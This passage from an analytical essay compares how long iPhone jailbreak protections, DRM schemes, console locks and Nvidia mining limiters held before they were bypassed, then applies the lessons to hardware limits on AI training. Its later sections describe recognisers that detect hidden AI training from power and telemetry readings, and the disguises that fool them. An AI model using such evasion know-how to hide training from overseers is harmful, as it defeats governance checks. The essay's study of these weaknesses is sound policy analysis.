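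Apple had fixed the flaw that checkm8 exploits by the time it made the A12 chip, but it could not update the boot ROMs of older phones. It was still selling one of them, the iPhone 8, when checkm8 came out. The jailbreak tool palera1n still uses the flaw seven years later.

The A12 and A13 have a different flaw. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, which exploits a fault in how the chips' USB hardware handles incoming data. According to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026), the older A11 is safe because its software corrects for the fault, and the A14 and later chips are safe because they set up their memory protection properly. The A13 was harder to exploit than the A12 because it made better use of pointer checks at this stage.

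The A12's boot ROM therefore had no publicly known exploit for nearly eight years, and the A13's for nearly seven. Outsiders cannot tell how long the flaw was known privately. According to *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips* (Belic, 2026), Paradigm Shift sells hacking tools to government agencies, though it reported this flaw to Apple before publishing it.

### What an exploit is worth

Hackers can sell the flaws they find if they keep them secret, but publishing a jailbreak gives Apple the information it needs to fix them. The hacker Pwn20wnd told Vice that iPhones were getting more secure every year partly because Apple learned from public jailbreaks.

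Prices for iPhone exploits have risen sharply. In September 2015 Zerodium, a company that bought exploits and resold them to governments, offered $1 million for a jailbreak of iOS 9 that worked through a web page or message. A few weeks later, Pangu Team released a less powerful jailbreak for free. Zerodium's top offer for an iPhone exploit reached $2 million in 2019, and in 2024 its rival Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million.

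Apple pays for flaws too. Its highest reward was $200,000 in 2016 and $1 million in 2019. In October 2025 it announced a top reward of $2 million, which bonuses could raise to more than $5 million.

These figures overstate what an ordinary jailbreak would sell for, because the top prices are for attacks that take over a stranger's phone remotely, often without the victim doing anything. A jailbreaker has the phone in hand and the owner's cooperation. But jailbreaks and remote attacks both usually need a way into the kernel, so the same vulnerability can be useful for either.

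High exploit prices are also an imperfect measure of a phone's security, because they partly reflect how much governments want access. Supply can still exceed demand, as it did in May 2020, when Zerodium stopped buying several types of iPhone exploit for a few months because it had received too many.

Police forces and their suppliers are another market. Like jailbreakers, they often have the phone in hand. Paganini (2026), in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*, notes that checkm8 led to years of forensic data extraction as well as jailbreaking. The same people sometimes work on both. opa334, who develops the Dopamine jailbreak, works at Cellebrite Labs, part of a company that sells phone-extraction tools to police.

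#### Locks that fail in private

Some buyers can therefore bypass a restriction while the public cannot. According to Calif's *Learning to Jailbreak an iPhone with Claude (Part 1)*, a leaked commercial spyware kit called Coruna contained a complete set of exploits for iOS 17, from the web browser to the kernel, and Google had caught attackers using it. The kit probably worked for its customers during part of the long period when iOS 17 had no public jailbreak.

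The 326 days for iOS 26 likewise show only how long the public waited, and well-funded attackers may have got in much sooner.

Calif's own work suggests that finding flaws may now be getting cheaper. The company writes that AI is turning skills that took years to learn into a commodity. If so, more people may be able to afford a private bypass, though Apple can also use AI to find and fix flaws.

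### Did owners lose interest?

A rival explanation is that jailbreaks became rare because fewer people wanted them. Apple gradually added features that owners had once jailbroken their phones to get. According to iClarified, many official iOS features began as unofficial modifications, and jailbreaking drove innovation in multitasking, notifications and widgets. Since 2024, EU rules have also required Apple to allow other app stores there, which led Bada (2026) to ask in *La renaissance du jailbreak* who still needed a jailbreak. In the most popular comment under MacRumors' report on Dopamine 3.0, a reader asked whether people were still jailbreaking.

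The response to usbliter8 fits this explanation. In 2026 hobbyists got working code that exploited a permanent flaw in millions of phones, but seven weeks later the code was still only a proof of concept, according to iClarified. A larger community might have turned it into a jailbreak by then. But the delay may have had technical causes, because exploiting the flaw does not defeat every later protection on those phones.

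The order of events suggests that interest also fell because jailbreaks became scarce. iDownloadBlog dates the steepest decline to the release of iOS 18, when people had already waited a year for an iOS 17 jailbreak. As the number of jailbroken phones fell, developers had less reason to write modifications for them, which in turn gave owners less reason to jailbreak. Some demand survived. *iOS 26 Frustrations Grow as Users Seek Jailbreak Fixes Without Reliable Tools* (IBTimes UK, April 2026) reported a surge in fake jailbreak tools aimed at frustrated iPhone owners.

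Jailbreaks most likely became rare because Apple made them much harder to build, the market gave the few people who could build them a reason to keep them secret, and declining interest reduced the number of volunteers. Declining interest among hobbyists cannot explain why spyware companies, which had plenty of money and motivation, needed such expensive exploits, or why professional testers went without jailbreaks. Cellebrite wrote that new iPhones could not be jailbroken reliably, and that security teams had lost useful ways to inspect how apps behave.

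### Android phones

Many makers of Android phones let owners unlock their phones officially, so these owners do not need to find a security flaw. On Google's Pixel phones, for example, an owner can turn off the requirement for approved system software, although doing so erases the phone's data.

Unlocking a phone can still stop some features and apps from working. Samsung phones permanently record the unlocking in a fuse, which disables features such as the secure folder. Banks and other companies can use a Google service to check whether a phone is running approved software, and their apps may not work if it is not. This check is a form of remote attestation, and it lets makers discourage a use without blocking it.

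Some phone makers have stopped offering official unlocking. Huawei stopped issuing unlock codes in 2018, and Samsung removed the unlock setting from its One UI 8 software in 2025. Owners of those phones now need a security flaw to get around the restrictions, as iPhone owners do. These changes may test the theory, raised about the PlayStation 3, that giving hobbyists official access delays attacks. It is too early to judge the result for Samsung.

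### SIM locks

A SIM lock ties a phone to one mobile network, usually so that the network can recover the discount it gave on the phone's price. It is separate from the restriction on what software the phone can run, so jailbreaking does not remove it. On early iPhones, the lock was in the firmware of the modem, the part that communicates with the network.

Owners got around SIM locks in several ways. In August 2007 George Hotz unlocked an iPhone by soldering, a method that had to be repeated on each phone and that few owners could carry out. In November 2009 he released a program that unlocked any iPhone of two models if its modem ran a particular firmware version. The program did not work on other versions.

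Most owners could also get their network to unlock the phone lawfully, typically after paying off the contract. On later iPhones this meant changing a record on Apple's servers, which the phone then checked. This made the phone itself harder to attack, but it let network employees unlock phones in bulk.

According to US prosecutors, a man began bribing AT&T call-centre workers in 2012 to unlock phones for paying customers, and later had them install malware on the company's computers. The scheme unlocked nearly two million phones and cost AT&T more than $200 million. The phones received what looked like genuine permission, so the conspirators did not have to defeat a signature check on any of them.

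In some countries regulators ended the restriction altogether. Canada banned the sale of locked phones in 2017, and the UK did so in 2021.

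## What does the cracking of DRM show?

The DRM on films, music and games is an easier target than the lock on a graphics card, because each work has to be unlocked on only one device. Once somebody has made an unprotected copy, other people can copy that file without breaking a lock. A limit on processing has to be lifted separately on every device, so someone who wants full speed from a thousand graphics cards must unlock all thousand.

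Suppose an expert needs 1,000 hours to find a bypass and 10 hours to apply it to each device. Supplying a film to a million viewers takes 1,010 hours, because the expert unlocks one player and viewers can then copy the film. Unlocking a million graphics cards takes about ten million hours. A lock that is nearly useless for protecting a film could therefore be quite effective at limiting computation.

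A trained AI model is a file, so people can copy it as they would a film, but a limit on training applies before that file exists.

### DVD encryption

DVDs went on sale in Japan in November 1996 with a lock called the Content Scramble System. Each licensed type of player held a secret key. Every disc stored about 400 encrypted copies of its own key, one for each possible player key, so any licensed player could unlock any disc.

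In October 1999 a small group that included Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS, a program that made unprotected copies of DVDs. The group had found a decryption key in a software DVD player whose maker hadn't hidden it properly.

The system's designers had planned for leaks, since film companies could leave a leaked key off future discs. But the encryption was weak. Its keys were only 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and design flaws let an attacker skip most of them. Within weeks of DeCSS's release, a programmer called Frank Stevenson published an attack that found a disc's key in under a minute on an ordinary PC, without any player key. Film companies could not switch to stronger encryption because millions of existing players could not have read the new discs.

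The lock lasted nearly three years, but this probably overstates its strength. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002) notes that it was broken very soon after better compression, larger disks and faster connections made sharing films practical. Similarly, the memory limit on Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining card went unbroken until people wanted the memory.

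### Blu-ray's replaceable keys

Blu-ray and its rival HD DVD went on sale in 2006 with a lock called AACS, whose designers expected players to leak keys. Each new disc carries a block of data from which every approved player can calculate the disc's key. If a player's keys leak, the licensing body changes the block on future discs so that those keys no longer work, while other players are unaffected.

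In December 2006 a hacker known as muslix64 published a program for copying HD DVDs, after finding that a software player left the films' keys readable in the computer's memory. The method also worked on Blu-ray discs by January. In February 2007 another hacker published a key that unlocked every disc released by then in either format.

The licensing body withdrew the compromised keys, and owners of the affected software players had to install an update to play new films. Hackers had the new general key about a week before discs with the replacement keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007. Similar rounds followed for years, and companies sold copying programs that they updated after each change.

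Replacing the keys could protect only future discs, not those already in the shops, and only until somebody found another badly protected player. It also depended on honest owners installing updates, which they had a reason to do because they wanted to watch new films.

### How Intel's change locked out disc owners

The licensing rules for Ultra HD Blu-ray, which arrived in 2016, were stricter for computers. A PC could play the discs only if its processor had SGX, an Intel feature that sets aside an area of memory that even the operating system cannot read. The player software handled its keys in that memory, where the PC's owner could not read them.

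Researchers repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from these protected areas. Intel then dropped SGX from its consumer Core processors, starting with the 11th generation, which reached desktops in 2021, but kept it in server chips. As a result, someone with a newer computer couldn't play the film with licensed software, even with a suitable drive and screen and a lawfully purchased disc. Many older PCs could play it, as could a separate disc player.

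Unprotected copies of Ultra HD films had been circulating for several years by then, and they played on any reasonably fast computer, so the loss of SGX affected only people who had followed the rules. This failure happened without an attacker, because the restriction relied on a component that one company controlled and dropped for its own reasons.

### The HDCP master key

HDCP encrypts the picture as it travels from a player to a screen, to stop people from recording the signal from the cable. Intel developed it, and the first version appeared in 2000. Any player has to work with any screen, even if the two have never been connected before and have no internet access.

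The designers solved this with a secret 40-by-40 master table of numbers. Each device received a public identification number and 40 secret numbers, which were sums of entries from the table. When two devices exchanged identification numbers, each used the other's to select which of its own secret numbers to add up. Because the table was symmetric, both reached the same total, which they used as their shared key.

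The scheme was weak because it used only addition. Each device's 40 secrets gave 40 simple equations about the master table, so the secrets from about 40 devices would give 1,600 equations, enough to work out all 1,600 numbers in the table. Cryptographers published this attack in 2001. In September 2010 someone anonymously posted the master table online, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine.

HDCP included a list of revoked devices, but anyone with the master table could create any number of new identities that looked legitimate. Only a new scheme could fix this. Intel had already designed one for the second version of HDCP, which 4K screens and players use.

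The leak probably did little to help film piracy, because copying a Blu-ray disc directly was easier than capturing the signal from a cable. For the same reason, the nine years between the published attack and the leak are weak evidence that the lock was strong.

### Streaming

A streaming service sends encrypted video, along with a licence that contains the key. Google's Widevine, which many services use, offers different levels of protection. At the software level, an ordinary program decrypts the video and is designed to hide the key from the computer's owner. At the highest level, decryption happens in a protected part of the processor that the operating system cannot read. Services often reserve 4K for devices with hardware protection and limit those with only software protection to lower resolutions.

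In January 2019 the security researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken the software level after a few evenings of work. Attackers have also extracted keys from the hardware level by exploiting flaws in particular phone chips. A service can stop trusting a device whose keys have leaked, but it cannot recall films already copied with them. Unprotected 4K copies of popular series now often appear within hours of release.

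Hardware protection makes it much harder for an ordinary subscriber to save a 4K film. If the same protection enforced a limit on computation, most owners might still be unable to exceed the limit even after a few experts had bypassed it. The film industry benefits less from this protection because a few experts can supply copies to everyone else.

### The darknet paper

Biddle and colleagues, four engineers at Microsoft, had set out this problem in general terms. By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people share copies, from CDs passed between friends to internet file sharing. The argument rests on three assumptions:

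1. Some users will be able to copy anything that is widely distributed.
2. People will copy things when they can and want to.
3. Fast connections link these people.

The first assumption implies that every popular film will leak, whatever the DRM, because some expert will break the lock or obtain the film before it is locked. The other two imply that the leaked copy will spread. The paper's phrase for a class break is "break once, break everywhere", and its example is DVD encryption. But even a lock without this weakness would fail to contain a film, because one unlocked player is enough to leak it.

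How much DRM achieves therefore depends largely on how quickly copies travel. Even sophisticated DRM would be ineffective if copies reached everyone instantly. But if people shared only within small, isolated groups, somebody would have to break the DRM again in each group, so even weak DRM would work well. Courts had already shut down Napster, a file-sharing service with a central index, but the engineers expected sharing among friends to continue and become more efficient.

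The paper concludes that sellers have to compete with piracy on convenience and price. Stronger protection might reduce sales, because a locked song is less useful than a pirated one, so a seller would probably earn more from unprotected files.

Later events support most of this. Films and series still leak, as the first assumption predicts, and streaming services attracted hundreds of millions of subscribers mainly by being easy to use and fairly cheap. In 2009 Apple removed DRM from the songs in its online store, which fits the paper's reasoning. Subscription services, however, kept DRM and prospered, probably because subscribers who watch through the service's own app rarely notice it. The paper describes a similar case in DVDs, which succeeded "beyond the wildest expectations of the industry" despite their restrictions.

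#### Detectors inside the player

The engineers also considered a restriction that, like Nvidia's mining limiter, would have to recognise a forbidden use. Film companies would hide a mark in each film, and a detector in every player would block marked films from playing without permission.

They gave several reasons to expect failure. A player with a detector is less useful than a rival without one, so manufacturers would not add a detector unless the law required it. Owners could replace a software detector. They also predicted that a hardware detector, which would be difficult to update, would be ineffective within days, although consumers expected to keep the hardware for years.

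The Blu-ray industry tried a version of this anyway. Since February 2012 its licensing rules have required new players to detect Cinavia, an inaudible mark in a film's soundtrack, and to mute the sound of unauthorised copies. The prediction that a detector would last only days was too pessimistic as a general rule, since even the first version of Nvidia's limiter lasted 19 days. The argument about rival products was more accurate, since viewers of copied films could avoid Cinavia by using a device without a detector, such as a PC running free software.

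### Denuvo, a lock that only has to buy time

Some sellers need a lock to hold only while a product is new. Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto, sells protection for PC games on this basis. Publishers pay by subscription. They often remove the protection after a few months because the cost rises the longer they keep it (McNally, 2026, *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*). Square Enix often does so after six months, according to Notebookcheck.

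William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, tried to measure what this delay is worth. The sample was 86 Denuvo-protected games released on the Steam store between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so Volckmann estimated them from the number of user reviews and players.

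Crackers defeated some games within days and others much later or never. Volckmann treated this timing as close to random and compared the revenue of cracked games with that of games whose protection still held. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* gives the main results:

- A crack in the first week reduced a game's revenue by about 20%.
- A crack after six weeks reduced it by about 5%.

A game that would otherwise earn $50 million would lose $10 million if cracked early and $2.5 million if cracked later, so the extra weeks of protection are worth about $7.5 million. After 12 weeks, the remaining sales were so small that a crack made almost no difference, according to Heise's *Games*.

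Press accounts disagree about the average loss. Slashdot puts it at 19%, while Heise gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first 12 weeks. The estimates also depend on cracks being randomly timed. If crackers worked first on the games they expected to be most popular, for instance, cracked and uncracked games would have sold differently even without the cracks. Because every game in the sample had Denuvo, the comparison cannot count customers who refuse to buy games with it.

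Even so, a loss of 20% suggests that a fair number of customers buy a game because no crack is available. Players commonly believe that such customers don't exist, and one reader of Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked, company promises countermeasures against new DRM bypasses* called them "a myth".

#### Bypasses beneath the operating system

In late 2025 game pirates developed a bypass for Denuvo's DRM that uses a hypervisor, the kind of program that enforced the lock on the Xbox 360. A PC's owner can install a hypervisor beneath the operating system, and this one returns false information when Denuvo checks the computer. By spring 2026 a popular cracking forum was reporting that every Denuvo game except those for virtual reality had been cracked or bypassed, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*. A bypass for Capcom's *Pragmata* appeared two days before the game's official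 launch.

To use the bypass, players have to turn off Windows security features that keep unapproved code out of the deepest parts of the system. Tom's Hardware warns that malware could then take over the computer almost unnoticed, and the bypass's own developers gave similar warnings.

A separate cracker, known as voices38, removes Denuvo's checks from the games themselves, so players can leave Windows' protections on. voices38 took about a month to crack *Pragmata*, according to Notebookcheck, but cracked a new LEGO Batman game almost as soon as it went on sale. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports that the cracker's output also grew, with five games cracked on a single day in September 2026.

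Biddle and colleagues wrote that tying a program to one computer requires that nobody can fake the computer's identity or alter the code that checks it. The hypervisor defeats Denuvo roughly by faking the identity, and voices38 does it by altering the code.

The two methods also spread differently. Every player who uses the hypervisor has to run it on their own computer, much as every owner of a limited graphics card has to unlock their own card. In contrast, voices38 does the difficult work of cracking a game once, and everyone else downloads the result, as they would a copied film.

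A bypass on launch day leaves a game unprotected during the early weeks, when Volckmann found that protection was most valuable to publishers. Publishers may lose less than 20% when the only early bypass is the hypervisor, because some players will not take the security risk. Volckmann's sample ended before this method existed, so it cannot be used to check whether the loss is smaller.

Irdeto promised stronger versions of Denuvo in March 2026 but ruled out moving its own checks beneath the operating system. In September, Denuvo sued the cracker voices38 under US anti-circumvention law. The group behind the hypervisor bypasses reportedly shut down that month, after a member mentioned the legal risk, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). By November, however, Denuvo's requests to Discord,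 Reddit and Valve had not revealed voices38's name, and voices38 had just released a crack for another new game, according to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*.

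## Which locks lasted longest, and why?

The Xbox One's lock lasted about 400 times as long as the first iPhone's, which hackers opened in 11 days according to *Playstation 3 Hacking*. The table lists the main cases from shortest to longest. Times run from a product's release to the first publicly available method of breaking its lock. "Repairable" means the maker could fix the flaw on devices it had already sold.

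| Restriction | Where enforced | Time to first public bypass | Class or per-device break | Repairable? | What unlocking cost the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First iPhone | Operating system | 11 days | Class | Yes | Prompt updates |
| Mining limiter, version 1 | Driver and firmware | 19 days | Class | No | Newer drivers |
| Wii | Disc drive | 1 month | Per-device, later class | No | An add-on chip |
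| Mining limiter, version 2 | Driver and firmware | 89 days (partial), 354 days (full) | Class | In principle, by a new driver | 30% of full speed, later nothing |
| Xbox | Start-up code | 4 months | Per-device, later class | No | Hardware work at first |
| Xbox 360 | Disc drive | 1 year or less | Per-device | Partly | Online play, if banned |
| iOS 26, older iPhones | Operating system | 326 days | Class | Yes | Later updates |
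| Switch | Boot ROM | 1.1 years | Class | No | Online play, if banned |
| DVD | Discs and players | Nearly 3 years | Class | No | Nothing |
| PlayStation 4 | Operating system | About 2 to 4 years | Class | Yes | Online play |
| PlayStation 3 | Operating system | 3.8 years | Class | Yes, until owners could reinstall old software | Online play |
| GeForce tensor limit | Firmware | About 4 to 8 years | Class | In principle, by new firmware | No loss reported |
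| CMP 170HX, memory up to 64 GB | Firmware | Nearly 5 years | Class | In principle, by new firmware | Little; reversible |
| CMP 170HX, remaining parts | Fuses | Just over 5 years | Per-device | No | Risk of ruining the card |
| HDCP, first version | Player and screen | About 10 years | Class | No | Nothing |
| Xbox One, 2013 model | Boot ROM | 12.3 years | Per-device | No | Hardware work and unreliable starts |
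| Switch 2 | Several layers | None after 1 year | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| iPhone 16 | Several layers | None after about 2 years | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Depth in the hardware

Much of the comparative work on these locks comes from people who broke them. Michael Steil's table in *Playstation 3 Hacking* covers 13 devices, including a pay-TV box, an iPod and two handheld consoles, and Steil sees a clear correlation between how good a lock was and how long it lasted. The figures partly support this. Among the two devices with a hypervisor, the Xbox 360's lock lasted 12 months and the PlayStation 3's about four years. The locks on the ten other devices with a recorded time lasted a median of two and a half months.

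Depth alone poorly predicts how long a lock lasts, though. Four locks that relied on a boot ROM, hidden start-up code or fuses lasted four months, 1.1 years, just over five years and 12.3 years. When bushing and colleagues compared four consoles on 14 security features, they found that all four had a boot ROM on the chip and used public-key cryptography. The consoles lasted between one month and 3.8 years.

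How deep a lock sits in the hardware seems to affect how it is bypassed more than when. The Switch's boot ROM contained a programming error, so one exploit worked on every early console. The Xbox One's boot ROM had no known error of that sort, so the attacker had to disturb each chip electrically. Putting code deep in the hardware therefore helps if the code is correct, but makes matters worse if it isn't, because nobody can repair it.

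Even a lock built deep into a chip does little if the owner can avoid triggering it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* simulates ways to slow AI work inside a graphics chip. Cutting one on-chip resource to an eighth reduced speed by up to 80% and required negligible extra circuitry. Software could not reach the controls. But the paper treats the question of when to apply the slowdown as a separate research problem.

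### Recognising an activity or approving code

Nvidia's mining limiter let any program run but was designed to detect one activity, cryptocurrency mining. Sophos described it as acting against software that Nvidia "thinks" is mining. Consoles and iPhones instead check whether the device's maker has approved a program, regardless of what the program does.

Attackers can avoid a recogniser by changing how a program behaves until it no longer fits its description, which requires no key or security flaw. This does not work against an approval check, because the altered program no longer matches its signature. Attackers must instead find a flaw in approved code or in the check itself, or obtain a genuine signature.

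The table is only weak evidence that approval lasts longer than recognition. Both listed versions of the mining limiter failed at least partly within three months, while approval checks lasted from 11 days to 12 years. But the limiter is a single product family, and its first version failed because Nvidia released the wrong driver, a mistake unrelated to how well recognition works. Experiments in which researchers build a recogniser and then try to fool it are more informative.

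Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a program to recognise AI training from nine routine readings, such as a graphics card's power use and temperature. It was right 98.2% of the time across nine Nvidia graphics card models. In five further rounds, they invented ways to disguise the training and retrained the program on them. It learned to catch every disguise it had been shown, but caught between 43% and 87% of unfamiliar ones designed with knowledge of its inner workings.

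Rahman and Tajdari regard that last round, in which a developer has stolen the regulator's recogniser, as a disaster scenario. For a limiter built into a consumer product, it is closer to normal, because every buyer owns a copy of the recogniser and can try disguises in private until one works. The maker can retrain the recogniser afterwards, but this affects only owners who install the new version.

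Disguising a workload to avoid a recogniser usually makes it run slower. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing to one Nvidia H200 with an external probe, and distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The four disguises they tried reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise against a recogniser trained on the other three. It still caught three of the four at least 99% of the time, and the hardest one 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule that checked for a brief dip in power.

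The losses on graphics cards were similar. Miners using NBMiner gave up about 30% of their speed to stay below Nvidia's limit, and programs that avoided the slow instruction on the CMP 170HX lost half. A recogniser may therefore still slow people considerably even if they can avoid it, although NiceHash later let miners avoid Nvidia's limiter with almost no loss of speed.

Both experiments also depend on readings that haven't been tampered with. Gargiulo and Kulp used their own probe because an operator who controls the software can forge a card's readings or replay old ones. A recogniser inside the device therefore needs signed software to protect it, and it can fail if that protection fails or if it doesn't recognise a program.

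#### False alarms and lost uses

A recogniser also wrongly flags some people who are doing nothing forbidden. Rahman and Tajdari's recogniser caught 98.9% of training but also flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 computers are training a model. At those rates, it would probably flag 9 or 10 of them, along with about 30 of the other 990. About three-quarters of the slowed computers would therefore belong to people doing something else. This problem was less visible in the experiment because about 62% of the test runs were training.

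The maker can reduce false alarms by making the recogniser less sensitive, but that leaves more room for disguised activity.

Allowing only approved code avoids this trade-off but prevents general use of the device. That is acceptable on a console, which people buy to play licensed games, but not on a graphics card. Wuebbling notes that users keep finding new applications for Nvidia's chips, such as weather simulation and gene sequencing. Nvidia could not list all such programs in advance, and if it required approval, a student would need its permission to run a homework exercise.

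A long list of approved programs is also harder to secure. Prado describes three original Xbox games that failed to check the length of data in saved-game files. Microsoft had approved the games, and they ran with full control of the console, so a flaw in one of them was enough to defeat the lock. If each approved program independently had a one in 1,000 chance of containing such a flaw, a list of 1,000 programs would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one. The Xbox One reduced this danger by confining games to a separate virtual machine.

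A third design licenses a set amount of use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that reads a signed licence, meters something such as clock cycles or energy, and slows down when the licence requires it. Disguising one activity as another would not evade a meter that counts all activity, but the meter also could not distinguish a long scientific simulation from a long training run. The paper says that ways of circumventing the slowdown need further study.

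### Online services and forced updates

According to Prado, console makers learned that technical protection was not enough, so they also threatened users with the loss of online services. Someone who jailbreaks a PlayStation 4 loses access to Sony's network, and Prado argues that this loss outweighs the benefits of jailbreaking for people who value online play.

The times in the table cannot test this well, because losing a service deters ordinary owners from using a bypass more than it stops an expert from finding one. The number of users is a better measure. The Wii's lock lasted one month. Four years later, the Homebrew Channel, a program for launching unofficial software on the Wii, had about one million users among 73 million consoles (1.4%), according to slides by bushing and colleagues. But that figure leaves out people who only played copied games, and most owners may have had no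 interest in unofficial software.

A service helps a lock last only if the maker controls something the owner wants. Miners were online all day, but they needed nothing from Nvidia's servers. Using a service as leverage can also make enemies, as Sony found when it forced owners to choose between Linux and online play.

Forced updates help mainly after a lock has first been bypassed. They closed the PlayStation 4's published flaws and made most iPhone jailbreaks short-lived. They could not fix the flaw in the Switch's boot ROM, and they were less useful on the Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 once owners could return to older software. Updates sometimes removed protection. Nvidia's driver 470.05 lacked most of the mining limiter, and iOS 12.4 brought back a flaw that Apple had already fixed.

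Apple's services give owners a reason to install updates, an advantage Nvidia lacked with miners. This may partly explain the difference between the two companies' records, but it doesn't explain why the first iPhone's lock lasted only 11 days.

### A lawful outlet for hobbyists

Steil claims that the PlayStation 3 would never have been hacked if Sony had kept Linux. The two consoles in the table that allowed hobby software without an extra kit, the PlayStation 3 and the Xbox One, both lasted unusually long. A commenter in crtasm's thread recalled a Microsoft developer saying that the Xbox One's developer mode was meant to separate hobbyists from pirates. On the original Xbox, both groups had to break the same lock.

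Letting hackers run their own software can also give attackers a place to start. Sony's Linux feature had kept many hackers content, but one reader of *Playstation 3 Hacking* pointed out that George Hotz used it to find the hypervisor exploit.

Letting people run their own software also doesn't satisfy those who want the forbidden use itself. GeForce cards already ran any program a hobbyist wrote, but miners still wanted the limiter removed. On the PlayStation 3, the group fail0verflow found that practically the only people who used its exploits were interested in piracy. The group had made Linux work again, but it was not very useful without a graphics driver.

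### What a bypass is worth

Suppose a bypass costs *F* to find and *c* to apply to each device, and is worth *v* to each of *n* owners. Finding it is profitable if *n*(*v* − *c*) is greater than *F*. With a class break, *c* is close to zero, so a bypass that costs $100,000 to find and is worth $50 to each owner breaks even at about 2,000 owners. If *c* is greater than *v*, the bypass loses money however many owners there are. Microsoft applied this reasoning when it aimed to make modifying an Xbox One cost more than the price of ten games.

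The payoff from breaking a lock explains the table's oddest entries well. HDCP lasted about ten years, longer than any other lock in the table except the Xbox One's, even though cryptographers had published an attack on it in 2001. Pirates had easier ways to copy films. The CMP 170HX's memory limit lasted until memory became expensive. Steil says the Nintendo GameCube's weak lock survived for 12 months because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox.

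The iPhone is harder to explain this way. Exploits became extremely valuable, but public jailbreaks became rarer, partly because buyers will pay more for a flaw that stays secret. Paying for a search also doesn't reliably produce a bypass. One reader of *Playstation 3 Hacking* argued that few investors would fund a search without knowing whether there was anything to find, and that companies usually exploit what hobbyists have already discovered. Steil considered PSJailbreak the first case in which a company found a bypass before hobbyists did.

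Of the six explanations, payoff best accounts for why some weak locks lasted. It does not account for the Xbox One, because Gaasedelen put great effort into the oldest model and still found it very difficult. The design of the lock probably mattered more in that case.

### Failures outside the lock

Some restrictions failed even though nobody broke the mechanism itself. Nvidia's cards accepted driver 470.05 because its signature was genuine, which led Smith to call the company's driver team the weakest link. Some readers suspected that Nvidia had released the driver on purpose, but they offered no evidence. In the AT&T case, bribed employees and malware produced phone unlock permissions that appeared valid.

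Losing keys does the most damage. After fail0verflow explained Sony's signing error, George Hotz published a private key for the PlayStation 3. Sony sued and later settled, but Prado notes that the company could not easily revoke the key because the consoles' lowest layer of security relied on it. The HDCP master table also became public, though it is not known whether somebody stole or calculated it.

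Leaked code is less serious. No public bypass is known to have come from the theft of Nvidia's firmware code in 2022.

Nvidia's driver, the bribed employees and the lost keys each supplied permission that looked genuine, so moving the locks deeper into the hardware would not have prevented those failures.

### Weaknesses in the record

The table probably makes limits on graphics cards look weaker as a group than they are, because nobody keeps a full list of them and a limit that no one has broken rarely makes the news. This is a smaller problem for consoles, because almost all of their locks were broken. Chen wrote in 2019 that every console before the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had been modified for piracy.

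Private bypasses, by contrast, make locks look stronger, because the first public bypass may come long after the first one. A reader of *Playstation 3 Hacking* alleged that an early Xbox hack had circulated among pirates before it was released as a way to run Linux. 3mdeb's notes on Chen's talk describe a group that took Xbox chips apart layer by layer and got past their protections, though it is unclear which model they attacked. If a lock has to keep out one well-funded group, the times in the table are upper limits on how long it lasted.

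A lock can also last a long time because few people tried to break it. A commenter on Hacker News argued that Microsoft's best protection for the Xbox One was making a console that nobody cared enough to hack. That is an exaggeration, given the effort Gaasedelen needed, but time without a bypass is good evidence of a lock's strength only if skilled people were trying to break it.

Steil's readers also objected that the comparison groups unlike things. One wrote that it was like "comparing Apples with Trees", because the original Xbox lost its start-up protection permanently, while other consoles had flaws that an update could repair. The table here has the same weakness, since it counts a partial bypass of a mining limiter alongside complete control of a console.

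The cases are not independent either. Nvidia designed the restricted chip in at least seven of the 18 entries. The fail0verflow team worked on the Wii, PlayStation 3 and PlayStation 4, and Hotz attacked the iPhone and the PlayStation 3. Methods also spread. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) recounts how researchers used voltage glitches to read the boot ROM of the Switch's chip. Similar attacks on the Xbox One and the CMP 170HX came years later. Makers learn too. Pure Xbox (2026) reports that the attack on the 2013 Xbox One does not work on the later S and X models.

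Eighteen related cases are too few to separate six explanations that often occur together. The Xbox One, for example, had a deep lock, an approval check, online services, regular updates and a developer mode, and its games were often easier to copy on a PC. Its lock lasted 12 years, but we can't tell from this how much each factor contributed.

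## What would a firmware limit on AI training have to do?

No company is known to have built a firmware limit to stop consumer hardware from training AI. People who want to control AI training disagree about whether consumer hardware needs one, largely because they have different users in mind.

### Proposals that reach consumer hardware

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), goes furthest. *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

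Most of Plan A concerns data centres. Companies that make, buy or host AI chips would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell the chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan leaves consumer hardware alone at first because nobody could secretly link enough devices to train a frontier model, meaning one as large as the best of its day. The blog estimates that training one would take about 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

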